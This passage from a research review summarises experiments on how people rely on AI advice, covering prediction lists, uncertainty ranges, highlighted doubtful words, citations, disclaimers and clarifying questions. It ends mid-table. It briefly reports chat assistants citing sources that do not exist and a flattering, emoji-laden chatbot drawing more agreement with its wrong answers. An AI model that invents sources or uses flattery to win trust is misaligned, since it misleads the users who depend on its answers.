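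In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept it every time than to choose from the lists. Always accepting the first choice would also have worked better in the task with names. A list leaves the final choice to the user, which helps only if the user can tell the options apart. Participants also saw the right answer after every decision, so they could learn how far to trust the lists, whereas a patient rarely learns the right answer so quickly.

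*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a much harder task, with 1,000 possible labels for each image. The 600 participants saw either no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten, or a conformal list. Each person labelled 16 images, 12 of which the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur, snow and frost. Overall accuracy was 41% without the AI, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with the conformal list.

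The small overall differences hide large ones between kinds of image:

| Images | Average length of list | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 5 or 28 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, undistorted | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Hard, distorted | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

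On easy images, the model's top answer was always right, so the extra options only gave people more chances to choose wrongly. On hard, distorted images, the top answer was almost always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people with no AI. The conformal lists contained the right label for 90% of these images. People did far better with lists of about 30 labels than they did alone, but lists of about 91 labels did not improve on working alone.

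Accuracy on hard undistorted images also fell as lists got longer, from 74.2% with about eight labels to 52.8% with about 52, though the images with longer lists were probably harder as well. When people with conformal lists got an undistorted image wrong, the list had included the right label 60% of the time.

The distorted images broke the assumption behind the guarantee because the model's calibration images had no blur or snow. The lists still usually contained the right label because they grew much longer, but the theory does not ensure this. People also did not value the lists more than the other formats. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they offered an average of $1.78 for conformal lists, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for a single answer.

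### Whether people should have to choose from the list

An assistant can offer a list of possible answers as a suggestion or require the user to pick from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared these approaches in a study of 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about noisy images in 16 categories. In the strict version, people could choose only from the list, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and give a different answer.

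The strict version led to higher accuracy across all the competitive settings for list length. People were apparently not good at telling when the list had missed the right answer, so the freedom to leave it cost them more than it gained. In the strict version, accuracy is easy to break down:

accuracy = share of lists containing the right answer × share of those from which the person picks it

The best list for a user may be a shorter one that misses the right answer more often. Suppose long lists contain the right answer 98% of the time, and people pick it 80% of the time when it is there. Their accuracy is 78.4%. If shorter lists contain it only 90% of the time, but people pick it 92% of the time when it is there, accuracy rises to 82.8%. In the experiment, when the list contained the right answer, people were more accurate if it was shorter, except on very easy images.

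The strict version can hurt someone who already knows the answer. If a patient correctly suspects ringworm and the list offers only eczema and psoriasis, they have to give a wrong answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and presents a way to keep its frequency below a chosen limit. In the paper's tests on data from two human experiments, reducing this harm also reduced accuracy.

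A chat assistant can't stop a patient from believing they have ringworm, so the lenient version is closer to real use. It is more practical to choose when to show a list. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses answers from the 2,751-person experiment to train a system that decides, image by image, whether to show people the list. This fits the image-labelling results, where lists helped on some hard cases and hindered people on easy ones.

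### Why the guarantee can hold on average but fail a group

A list that contains the right answer 90% of the time overall may do so much less often for some users. If 80% of an assistant's users are adults and 20% are asking about children, the lists could be right for 95% of adults and only 70% of children:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each individual question, but mathematicians have proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data. A developer can instead calibrate separately for each group, for example by using past questions about children to set the cut-off for children. This works if there are enough past questions about each group, and many researchers have treated it as the standard for fairness.

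*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether calibrating conformal lists separately for each group of examples makes people's decisions fairer. In preregistered experiments on three tasks, some participants saw ordinary conformal lists, some saw separately calibrated lists, and some had no AI. Compared with having no AI, ordinary lists raised accuracy more for some groups than for others, and separate calibration widened that gap.

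Lists for a group the model finds difficult have to get longer to contain the right answer more often, while lists for the easier group can get shorter. People choose better from short lists, so this further helps the group that already had the better predictions. In the example above, parents would get lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time but are harder to use. The researchers recommend making the lists about equally long for every group instead, which was associated with smaller gaps in accuracy. However, the lists would then miss the right diagnosis more often for children, which is hard to accept if a missed diagnosis is dangerous.

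### How people respond to ranges and to the reason for doubt

Holstein and colleagues measured the weight of advice in two experiments on US house prices, each with 80 people. They also tested whether people respond differently to aleatoric uncertainty (from chance) and epistemic uncertainty (from gaps in the model's knowledge). Participants knew these as "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty", and had to pass a comprehension test on them.

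In the first experiment, each person estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw the AI's estimate with a range between ±3% and ±90%, and could revise their own estimate. Half read that the range reflected data uncertainty, and half that it reflected knowledge uncertainty. The weights below come from the researchers' fitted statistical model, where a weight of one means the person fully adopted the midpoint of the range.

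| Person's first estimate | Type of uncertainty | Range of ±3% | Range of ±90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI's range | Data | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Outside the AI's range | Knowledge | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Inside the AI's range | Data | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Inside the AI's range | Knowledge | 0.30 | 0.24 |

People whose own estimates fell outside the AI's range relied on the AI less when the range was wider, which is the effect a warning should have. The drop looked steeper for knowledge uncertainty, but the difference was not statistically significant.

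People whose first estimate fell inside the AI's range mostly kept it, however wide the range was. This is reasonable when the range is narrow, since the AI nearly agrees with them. But a range of ±90% around $100,000 runs from $10,000 to $190,000, so people who guessed $30,000 and people who guessed $180,000 can both take it as confirmation. The AI gives wider ranges when it knows less, so more users will then feel that it agrees with them.

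In the second experiment, everyone saw a range that combined both types of uncertainty, and half also saw a separate level for each type, from "very low" to "very high". Adding the levels barely changed average reliance. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 with the levels and 0.48 without them. Among those who saw the levels, the average weight was 0.88 when both were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. People responded to the two types in much the same way. In an exploratory analysis, they rejected advice outright more often if they could see that one type was high, though the result for knowledge uncertainty was just short of statistical significance.

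A chart meant to warn users about a model's uncertainty may also make them rely on the model more, even when the chart shows a lot of doubt. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that showing people the full distribution of a model's predictions for apartment rents brought their estimates closer to the model's, whatever the distribution's shape or width. Perhaps the chart made the model look more competent.

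*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) used a task closer to the questions people ask assistants, in which 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Showing either type of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with a plain prediction, and showing uncertainty from chance reduced it more. People were also modestly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful when it communicated uncertainty. The same team's earlier report, *Layers of Uncertainty* (2025), adds that low uncertainty raised trust above the level for a plain prediction, so the effect depended on how much uncertainty the AI expressed.

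### Whether relying less led to better decisions

None of these results on reliance shows that people's final estimates became more accurate. Holstein and colleagues deliberately measured only reliance, and relying less on insurance forecasts could be good or bad.

There is reason to think that people relied too little on forecasts that were uncertain because of chance. Suppose an AI's forecast of average medical costs for people like the user is off by $500, while the user's own guess at that average is off by $2,000. Accidents and illnesses then typically move the real bill another $3,000 in one direction or the other. Adding independent errors by their squares gives:

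AI: √(500² + 3,000²) ≈ $3,040

User: √(2,000² + 3,000²) ≈ $3,610

The AI is still the better guide despite its wide range, because chance affects the user's guess just as much. Ideally, uncertainty caused by chance would lead people to keep more money in reserve but not to switch to their own estimate. Uncertainty caused by missing knowledge is a better reason to discount the forecast. Participants in the insurance experiment did roughly the opposite.

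The exception is when users have information the AI lacks. Someone with a knee operation booked for March knows that next year will be expensive. A model without that information can only treat the operation as a matter of chance, so the user is right to move away from its forecast. An assistant could ask about planned treatment before giving a range, which would improve the forecast.

The house-price experiments can't show whether people should have treated the two types of uncertainty differently. In the first experiment, the researchers set the midpoint of the AI's range further from the true price when the range was wider, whichever type of uncertainty they named. It therefore made sense for people to rely less on wide ranges, and ignoring the type of uncertainty did them no harm.

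Experiments that measure accuracy have had more positive results, but mostly for formats other than ranges. Conformal lists improved people's choices in the tasks described above, as did the visual display of uncertainty in the 445-person experiment from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. For ranges on prices and costs, the evidence so far shows that people notice the doubt, which they must do before it can improve their decisions.

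### Using lists and ranges in a chat assistant

Conformal prediction works with LLMs when the possible answers are fixed. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) tested it on eight subjects, including clinical knowledge and college medicine. The researchers set the cut-off using half of the questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times with different splits. In every subject, the average share of lists that missed the right answer stayed within the chosen limit.

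Ordinary questions to an assistant are rarely multiple choice. If a tenant asks how to recover a deposit, there is no complete list of possible answers to score, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words. A developer could have the model generate many answers, group those with the same meaning and apply a cut-off to the groups. But if none of the generated answers is right, the list won't contain the right answer, whatever the cut-off. A long answer also usually mixes right and wrong statements, so it can't simply be included or excluded as a whole.

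The guarantee also depends on new questions being similar to the ones it was based on, which is hard to ensure because people ask assistants about almost anything and their questions change from month to month. A guarantee based on last year's medical exam questions may not hold for a worried parent's description of a rash.

Lists and ranges work best for parts of an answer that have a clear form, such as a likely diagnosis, a deadline or a cost, but even these can be misread. If an assistant is unsure of a drug dose and writes "between 100 and 500 mg", it may mean that the right dose is somewhere in that range, but a patient could easily read it as permission to take any amount up to 500 mg. It would be safer to direct the patient to the package leaflet. A list of two possible diagnoses is more useful than a dose range, particularly if the assistant explains how to tell them apart or if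 both call for the same next step.

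## Marking the doubtful part of an answer and showing sources

A chat assistant's answer usually contains several claims, and often only one or two are doubtful. When the parent asks about ibuprofen, the assistant may give a dose, the time between doses, a daily maximum and a warning about side effects. It can mark the claim it is least sure of, so that the parent knows what to look up, and link to a source the parent can check it against.

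### Why one score can mislead

Suppose an answer makes five claims. The assistant is 99% sure of four of them and 60% sure of the fifth, which gives the dose. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.99⁴ × 0.6, or about 58%, even though the average confidence is a reassuring 91%.

Now suppose the assistant is 91% sure of each of the five claims. The average is the same, and the chance that all five are right is about 62%. Neither score distinguishes this answer from the first, but a parent who gets the first answer should check the dose and can mostly believe the rest, while a parent who gets the second has no obvious claim to check first.

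Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing doubt about the same text:

- For the whole answer, they asked the model for one percentage and showed it as a red bar.
- For reasoning steps, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each a percentage. Users saw these as a diagram of linked boxes.
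- For single words, they coloured the background a darker red where the model had given the word a lower probability. Users could hover over a word to see the figure, or hide the colour below a threshold they chose.

### What a low word probability means

LLMs often write a long word in several pieces, each with its own probability. To get one figure per word, the researchers averaged the logarithms of those probabilities:

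uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its pieces)

Suppose a model writes "labetalol" in three pieces. It gives the first piece a probability of 0.4, and the other two are almost certain after that. The formula gives 1 − 0.4^(1/3), or 26%, although the model had a 60% chance of writing something else. Averaging can make a long drug name look more certain than it is.

A more basic problem is that a word can have a low probability just because the model could phrase the same fact in several ways, even if it gives the fact itself a high probability. The model that gives 0.45 to "every six hours" and 0.45 to "four times a day" puts 90% on the same schedule. But if it writes "every", that word gets an uncertainty of 55% and turns red. The next word, "six", may then have a probability of 0.99 and stay white, so the parent sees a warning on a harmless word and none on the number.

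The colours can also miss a wrong dose, which may stay white if the training text often repeats it.

### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested the three displays on 192 people in the United States, split into four groups of 48. Three groups each saw one display, and the fourth saw no marks. Nearly all the participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong. The answers included links, and the same page had a Google search panel. The researchers logged what people opened.

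| | No marks | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Decision accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Marking words raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, although it was meant to make people more careful. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so the marks did not help people tell them apart. Perhaps a few red words made all the white ones look as if someone had checked them. Some participants called the colours "visual noise", while others found them a useful guide to what needed checking.

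If the assistant were right nine times in ten, the same behaviour would raise accuracy from about 79% to 84% because people would agree with it more often. A developer could get that gain without marking anything, by telling users to trust the assistant.

Marking steps had a different effect. Agreement hardly changed, but people opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check and so felt less need to look elsewhere.

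People who saw step-level marks searched less, but they searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). In the group without marks, the difference was not significant. Some of the searches that people with marks skipped may therefore have been unnecessary. Even so, they accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no marks.

Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%, with no significant difference between the groups. One reason may be that the model's confidence was often too high. The researchers left it uncorrected to match what current systems would show. Several participants noticed that the confidence scores didn't fit the quality of the answers. The questions were also hard to check. One participant said they verified everything carefully and felt very confident, but they got only half of the answers right.

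The experiment can't show that the size of the marked unit caused these differences, because the format and the estimation method also changed. The word marks were colours based on probabilities, while the step marks were a diagram based on the model's self-reported confidence. A diagram of arguments might reduce searching even without percentages.

Highlighting, which Bo and colleagues also tested, worked better in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). In that study, some people choosing between products saw information that might be wrong highlighted in colour. They spotted substantially more errors than people who saw no highlighting, and they made more accurate decisions. A product's specifications are probably easier to look up than the answer to a hard medical question, so a warning about them is easier to act on.

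### Marking doubtful claims in long answers

The longer an answer is, the more a user needs help deciding what to check first. *U-Lens* presents a system that marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as pairs of statements that conflict. Before building it, the researchers interviewed people and found that they look for all of these. One reader wondered how astronomers could have observed something in 1054 when the answer later said they first detected it in 1968.

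U-Lens uses a simple statistical model to predict whether each piece of an answer is supported, rather than colouring words directly by their probability. The model bases its prediction on the word probabilities and the type of text. To train it, the researchers had an LLM with web search label 7,059 pieces of 150 answers as supported or not. U-Lens puts the pieces least likely to be supported at the top of a list. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the assistant to clarify.

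Eighteen regular LLM users aged 18 to 26 tried U-Lens on biographies, historical events and scientific topics. They had to prepare an answer for a teammate but could check only five items. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model, so their estimates were comparable.

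| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Right judgements about the items checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. U-Lens clearly helped people find the errors. It is less certain that it helped them recognize an error once they were looking at it, and 18 people are too few to detect a modest improvement. The study also had no group that saw answers without any marks.

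Thirteen participants said the system pointed out details they would have taken for granted, such as a birthplace. But some stopped reading the unmarked text properly, and one said there was "no way" they would check an error in a sentence the system hadn't marked. If the marks cover four errors out of five, a user who reads only the marked text will miss the fifth, however obvious it is. It would be safer to prompt users to check a drug dose every time, whether or not the model seems unsure.

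### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Even when nothing in an answer is marked as doubtful, people look in it for signs of reliability. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the opening round, ChatGPT's first reply was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with nine of those replies. Over the whole session, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

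The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Half of its answers included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), and half included three links. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

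| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a warning should. Adding an explanation removed most of the links' benefit on wrong answers, perhaps because people see less reason to open a source after reading a convincing paragraph.

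Links with an explanation may still be better than links alone. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, people would have been right about 74% of the time with both links and an explanation, 72% with only an explanation and 69% with only links. People also found answers with both the most useful.

Links also didn't make people as doubtful as they should have been. When Theta was wrong and gave only links, two thirds of participants accepted its answer, and participants were more confident than with no links.

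Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on each question. People chose whether to click, so opening links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. People who opened a link still answered wrongly 63% of the time when Theta was wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

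Contradictions in an explanation also helped people catch errors. By chance, three of the 12 explanations Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. With only three examples, differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them, which could help the many people who miss them.

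### When a source raises trust without helping

Links can also make an answer look better supported to people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations.

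*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found much the same in a preregistered experiment with a large, nationally representative US sample. Links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when they were wrong or the AI had invented them. This matters because chat assistants sometimes misrepresent a source or cite one that doesn't exist, as Warren and colleagues note in the paper that tested source labels.

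These results are compatible with the benefit Kim and colleagues found, because their links led to good sources and a minority of people read them. With bad links, that minority would find nothing useful or would learn to distrust the answer, while everyone else would be just as reassured. A source helps a user catch an error only if the user opens it, finds the relevant passage and understands that it conflicts with the answer. If users open a source for 12% of wrong answers and notice the problem half of the time, they will catch 6% of the errors this way.

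A hedge might lead more people to check an answer's source. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*), people viewed the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers that didn't. But the pilot had only six participants, so a larger experiment would have to confirm the effect.

### Conversational style and a button for checking

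A friendly tone can work against all of these signals. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information back. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the assistant's style was more or less conversational, and which of four verification options people had:

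- no option
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people had to click to check the information before going on
- the same kind of button, but optional

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this happened because the conversational style weakened people's usual belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements.

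The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State University. Nearly half of the participants clicked when they had the option. This rate is high, probably because the button was part of the task and took one click.

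The study measured credibility rather than decisions. Every answer was false, so it also can't show whether people who verified a correct answer would keep trusting it.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on about half of them. The chatbot was neutral for some people and warm for others, opening with "Amazing question!" and using emojis and emotional words. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. A warm answer about a drug dose may therefore need a clearer warning than a neutral one.

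### How people check answers in ordinary use

People open sources even less often when an experiment doesn't put a verification button in front of them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that in a user study of several chat assistants, people clicked on sources less than 25% of the time on every platform. With ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered over a source about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. They were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

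Users on all of the platforms hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that people will look at evidence if it takes almost no effort. An assistant could therefore show the relevant sentence of the package leaflet beside the dose, instead of linking to the whole document.

Browsing records from Google users show a similar pattern. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely clicked on the sources cited in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above some search results. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google may show overviews mainly for questions that need less reading, so the overviews may not have caused the whole difference.

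*Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, the rate was above 70%. Users asked for support slightly more often when the answer was hedged.

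The answers in these records often sounded better sourced than they were. About 32% mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Both figures are rough. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* estimates that a third of the mentions of authority were false matches, and the saved records had lost some of the links that users saw. Even allowing for the false matches, answers that mentioned an authority outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to one.

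In these records, a user who looked up a dose without telling the assistant counts as having accepted it. Some of the checking that does appear is also weak, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system that made the claim rather than an outside source.

Yazan and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others nothing. Excluding other AI tools, only 1% of the pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

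People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. The study's design probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who searched the web could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. The parent who reads the package leaflet is in a better position, because the dose in the leaflet doesn't come from the same web pages as the chatbot's.

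## General disclaimers, clarifying questions and declining to answer

Many chat assistants show the same warning with every answer, usually that the AI can make mistakes. A parent who asks for an ibuprofen dose sees this warning whether the dose is right or wrong, so it can't help them tell which it is. Like a confidence score that never changes, the warning has no discrimination, but it can still help if it prompts people to check.

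### Comparing a disclaimer with two other warnings

Bo and colleagues tested a fixed disclaimer in a preregistered experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. After each answer, they saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Each time, they could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

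The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of advice:

- plain advice with an explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem"
- the same advice with doubtful words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if it was below about 61%
- advice that left the answer implicit, by arguing for an option without naming it or by omitting the last step of the jar calculation

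The researchers measured reliance only when a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count in the table as relying on the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The ratio is how often people followed good advice divided by how often they followed bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice.

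| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, overreliance | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Logic, underreliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Logic, ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars, overreliance | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45%* |
| Jars, underreliance | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |
| Jars, ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting and implicit answers also reduced overreliance on those questions, but people seemed to reject more good advice, though those increases were not significant.

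This matters more when the assistant is usually right. Suppose the advice on the logic questions were right in nine out of ten disagreements and people behaved the same way. They would correctly decide whether to follow it 64% of the time with plain advice, 70% with the disclaimer, 59% with an implicit answer and 53% with highlighting.

However, the evidence for the disclaimer is fairly weak. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with plain advice 12 times, because they defined reliance on the jar task in three ways. Only one comparison was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. The final answers to the logic questions were also no more accurate with any of the warnings than with plain advice.

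On the jar task, results under the other two definitions of reliance show how the warnings changed people's behaviour. When the researchers counted any move towards the advice as reliance, leaving the answer implicit cut overreliance from 85% to 57% but raised underreliance from 9% to 33%. Many people apparently ignored the advice rather than do the last step of the calculation. When the researchers counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, highlighting raised underreliance from 53% to 70%, so it seems to have made people follow good advice only partly. Under this definition, the disclaimer reduced overreliance from 32% to 21%.

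The disclaimer may have worked better on the logic questions because people could follow its instruction. They could reread the passage and test the AI's argument against it, but they couldn't see most of the beans in a photograph of a jar. A parent with a package leaflet can also check the AI's answer, but has to leave the chat to do so.

Bo and colleagues also asked how confident people were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. The disclaimer helped somewhat, in that people who followed the advice gained less confidence if it was bad. With the jars, only the group with implicit answers gained more confidence from correct choices than from wrong ones.

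The disclaimer only slightly increased the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer. Highlighting increased this relative time significantly more, and leaving the answer implicit nearly doubled it on the jar task. All three warnings made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate, and did not clearly improve anyone's decisions.

### What happens when people see the same disclaimer repeatedly

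Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, while a regular user of a chat assistant may see the same disclaimer thousands of times. If the assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, someone who checks every answer will find nothing wrong 95 times. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring the reminder, as they do with other alarms that are usually false. They suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are more likely, but they didn't test this or measure how quickly the disclaimer's effect fades.

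A warning can change behaviour in a real setting, at least at first. In a classroom experiment with 252 school students, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026, *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*) found that students asked for more help after a warning that the software's AI character might make mistakes. Asking for help may be a step towards catching a mistake, but it is not the same thing.

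Disclaimers can also make an assistant seem more credible. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific text written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer did not change credibility ratings, but a disclaimer about the AI's strengths raised them, and so did one about its limitations. Perhaps an assistant that admits its limits seems more honest.

Some of the 52 people Todkar (2026) surveyed in *The Transparency Trap* gave that explanation themselves. Todkar also varied where the disclaimer appeared and asked people to rate how much it had influenced their opinions, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end of the text and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Since people reported being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, we can learn very little from these ratings about whether disclaimers work.

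### Asking for missing facts

When an assistant is unsure because it lacks a fact the user can supply, such as a child's weight, asking for that fact can remove the uncertainty, while a disclaimer leaves it in place. If the right dose of a drug is 10 mg per kilogram and the child could weigh anything from 10 to 20 kg, the dose could be anything from 100 to 200 mg. Once the parent says the child weighs 14 kg, the assistant can give the dose as 140 mg.

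The question helps only with facts the user knows. If the assistant has wrongly learned that the dose is 20 mg per kilogram, it will ask the same question and recommend 280 mg, which is twice the right dose. Because it asked, the answer will also seem carefully worked out for this child.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether clarifying questions make people less careful with the answer that follows. Their 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, while for the other half it picked the preferences at random and answered immediately.

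Each participant got one plan that met all the stated requirements and two plans that each broke one. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves, and then recommended a lock that suited their choice but took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the plan with them.

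| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a plan with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the mistake | 38% | 30% |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in how often people pointed out the mistake. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly.

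Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct plans and 13 points for plans with a mistake, so the assistant's questions barely changed how well people told the two apart. Some of the increase was a real benefit, because the assistant had already asked about people's preferences and they requested fewer changes to suit them.

People were also more likely to overlook mistakes in the parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They accepted the whole plan 60% of the time when the mistake was in one of those parts, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They pointed out 23% of the mistakes in those parts and 37% of the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treated a topic as settled once they had answered a question about it. People may instead read a paragraph less critically when it matches their own choice, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

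The researchers kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups, but good questions should prevent some mistakes. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to cut the number of faulty plans by a quarter to keep people from accepting more of them. Without questions, if 20 plans in 100 are faulty and people accept 39% of those, they accept about eight. With questions, people accept 52% of faulty plans, so they accept about eight if only 15 are faulty. Questions about a child's weight could easily prevent that many mistakes, while questions about minor preferences might not.

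People may be even worse at catching the factual errors that matter in medical advice. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a statement that contradicted its source. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants apply extra checks to the parts of an answer they have asked about and show which requirements they have checked.

### Declining to answer below a threshold

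When neither the user nor the model has the missing fact, an assistant can decline to answer. In selective answering, the developer sets a confidence threshold, and the assistant answers only when its confidence meets that threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers. Developers may have to add this behaviour deliberately, since the usual training and testing discourage "I don't know".

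Suppose an assistant has answers to 100 questions. It has at least 90% confidence in 50 of them, and 48 of those are right. Another 30 have confidence from 70% up to 90%, and 23 of those are right. The other 20 have lower confidence, and nine are right. The developer could choose either 70% or 90% as the threshold:

| | No threshold | 70% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
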